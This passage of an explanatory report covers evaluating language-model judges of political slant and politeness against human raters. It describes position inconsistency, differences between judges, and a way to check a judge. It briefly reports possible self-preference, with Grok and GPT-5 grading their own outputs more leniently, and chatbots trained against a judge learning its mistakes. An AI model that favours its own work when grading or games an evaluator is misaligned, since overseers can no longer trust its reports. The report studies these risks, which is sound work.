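The closeness of the texts also affects the correlation. Dutta and colleagues chose transcripts from across the whole range of slant, which makes them easier to put in order than a random sample with many neutral ones. If a judge has a correlation of $r$ with people on one set of texts, its correlation on a set whose true slant varies $u$ times as much, with errors of the same size, is roughly

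$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.92$ and $u = 1/3$, this gives 0.62, so closeness alone could produce the whole gap between the studies. It probably didn't, because the users' identities and opinions moved the chatbots' replies by an average of about 4 to 6 points on the panel's 20-point scale, so the replies can't have been very alike.

Fu and colleagues also made their test hard by choosing the 100 replies from the condition in which the three judges agreed least, so agreement on the rest may well be better. The most likely explanation for the difference between the two studies is that the texts were hard and the raters less experienced, but nobody can separate these causes without knowing how much the volunteers agreed with one another.

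The slant study also differs in that the models had to predict how ordinary people would react. Republicans perceived more slant than Democrats did, so one prediction couldn't fit both. A model might match a trained assistant's reading of a text and still be wrong about how a Republican voter would see it.

### When inconsistency matters

Model judges, like people, can favour one position. If an evaluator swaps two texts and the judge changes its mind, it must have been wrong once. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, uses this to estimate error without any human ratings. In the simplest case, the judge is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ each time, independently, so its two answers conflict with probability

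$$2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

A judge whose answers conflict for 18% of pairs would then have an error rate of 10%. This method can't detect a preference for longer texts, because the judge would choose the longer text in both positions.

Li concludes that rankings become less reliable as the number of texts grows. With a 10% error rate, the chance that the best text wins both comparisons against each rival is 43% with five texts and 15% with ten.

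That calculation assumes that errors are equally likely for every pair, but Brocai and Becker (2026) found in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that they aren't. Six models compared pairs of school reading passages and pairs of student essays, seeing each pair in both orders. On the passages, GPT-5.4-mini made the same choice in both orders for 66% of pairs in the closest quarter and 96% in the furthest quarter.

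Mistakes on close pairs do little damage to a ranking. In the Bradley–Terry model, reversing one choice changes the evidence by the log-odds of the pair. The change is 0.08 for a pair that people split 52 to 48, and about 37 times as much, 2.94, for a pair they split 95 to 5.

The small model Gemma-3-4B, an extreme example, kept its choice for only 22% of the pairs of passages when their order was swapped. In all the others, it picked whichever text came first. Counting those pairs as ties still gave a ranking that correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano kept its choice for 78% of pairs, but its ranking correlated only slightly better, at 0.69.

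Across the twelve combinations of model and text collection, consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy. For close pairs the correlation was 0.25, which could easily be chance. Twelve results from educational texts aren't enough to show whether the same pattern holds for hostility or slant, but they are a good reason to report consistency separately for close and distant pairs.

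Accuracy on closely matched texts matters more when the evaluator has to choose between two similar chatbots. A judge that can distinguish a threat from an apology may not help decide which of two polite chatbots is slightly more polite.

### Judges that disagree and judges that favour themselves

The choice of judge can change the result, even among strong models. For *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), Vlahos, Bied and De Bie had Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek rate the neutrality of both encyclopedias' articles about 1,394 politicians. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. Agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.40, and all four gave the same rating only 24% of the time.

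The judges differed mainly in how strict they were. All four rated Wikipedia more neutral on average than Grokipedia, which the model Grok wrote, so any of them would have produced the same ranking. But the share of articles rated as biased depended almost entirely on which judge the researchers used.

The researchers had given the judges a detailed definition of neutrality. When 800 of the ratings were repeated without it, 86% stayed the same. The researchers take this as a sign that the definition didn't unfairly favour Wikipedia. But it also suggests that the judges relied largely on their own idea of neutrality, so an evaluator can't assume that a model will follow a rubric just because it is in the instructions.

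Another danger is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. Grok did rate Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia, but by less than the other judges did:

| Judge | Average bias, Grokipedia | Average bias, Wikipedia | Grokipedia higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.95 | 0.71 | 34% |
| Mistral | 0.28 | 0.19 | 48% |
| DeepSeek | 0.20 | 0.13 | 60% |
| Grok | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |

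Self-preference would produce this pattern, but Grok may instead be worse at telling the two encyclopedias apart. Vlahos and colleagues had no human ratings to show which judge was closest to people's views.

OpenAI's test of political bias has the same weakness, since GPT-5 thinking graded its own answers and rated them less biased than those of older models. OpenAI checked the grader against its example answers but reported no figure for agreement with human raters. Anthropic used Claude to grade answers in its test of Claude's even-handedness, then had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses even-handed when one hadn't done what the user asked.

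To test for self-preference when comparing two companies' chatbots, an evaluator can use a model from each company as a judge. Suppose people prefer chatbots A and B equally often, but the judge from A's company picks A 60% of the time and the judge from B's company picks B 60% of the time. Each judge is probably favouring its own style. If both judges pick A 60% of the time, they more likely share another preference, such as for longer answers. Averaging the two judges' results would cancel out the self-preference but not a shared preference.

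### Checking a model judge

Because published results vary so much, evaluators need to test a judge on their own texts:

1. Draw about 300 pairs at random from those the judge will compare, and have at least three people from each relevant group judge every pair.
2. Give the model the same question, texts and context, and show it each pair in both orders.
3. Calculate how often the model agrees with each person, and how often two people agree.
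4. Repeat the calculation for each group of raters, and separately for close and distant pairs.
5. Run the model on the same pairs again whenever its version or instructions change.

The third step is easy to get wrong because evaluators often compare the model with the majority vote, which is more reliable than any one person. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters then agree on 68% of pairs. A model exactly as accurate as one rater will agree with the majority of three on 74% of pairs, so it will wrongly appear better than a person.

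For the fourth step, evaluators should sort pairs by the gap between the texts' scores, not by how people voted on that pair. Raters agree perfectly on unanimous pairs by definition, so sorting by votes would make any model look bad by comparison. Sorting also leaves fewer pairs in each group, which makes the results less certain. If agreement is 70%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for 300 pairs and 9 for 100.

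An average can also hide a failure here. If members of each party agree with one another 70% of the time, but the model agrees with Democrats 72% of the time and with Republicans 58%, the model can stand in for Democrats but not for Republicans.

The fifth step requires no new human work because it reuses the existing human judgements. It matters because a company can update a model without notice, as Jigsaw did with Perspective API. But if the chatbots being evaluated change, the old pairs no longer represent their replies, and people have to judge new pairs.

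Researchers can also use the human sample to correct the model's results. Suppose the judge picks A in 60% of 5,000 comparisons. In a random sample of 300 of them, it also picks A 60% of the time, but people pick A only 54% of the time. Subtracting this six-point difference from the judge's overall result gives a corrected estimate of 54%. If the judge and the people disagree on a fifth of the pairs, the margin of error is about 5.2 points, compared with 5.6 for the 300 human judgements alone. With this simple correction, the 5,000 machine judgements add very little precision. Dutta and colleagues used a more elaborate correction to check their analysis of the eight features. The strongest feature, support for Republican views, moved a transcript's score by 17 points before the correction and 21 after it.

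### Where human raters have to stay

Any evaluation of perceived slant or offence needs human judges, because it measures how readers react. A model can predict those reactions, but only new human judgements can show whether the predictions are still right. Evaluations also need human judges when groups disagree, when the texts contain new slang or come from another culture, and when the decision depends on pairs of texts with similar ratings.

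Developers who use a model judge to improve a chatbot also need people to check the final version, because a chatbot trained to score well with the judge may have learned the judge's mistakes. Similarly, developers who aimed for low Perspective scores ended up removing harmless text. OpenAI warns that moving safety checks from people to models can reduce human oversight and amplify the models' own biases.

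A model judge is most useful for the easy comparisons. The shop could have one compare every pair of replies in both orders, then send human raters the pairs where its choice changes with the order. The shop should also send the raters a random sample of the remaining pairs, because a judge that doesn't recognise sarcasm will miss it in both orders.
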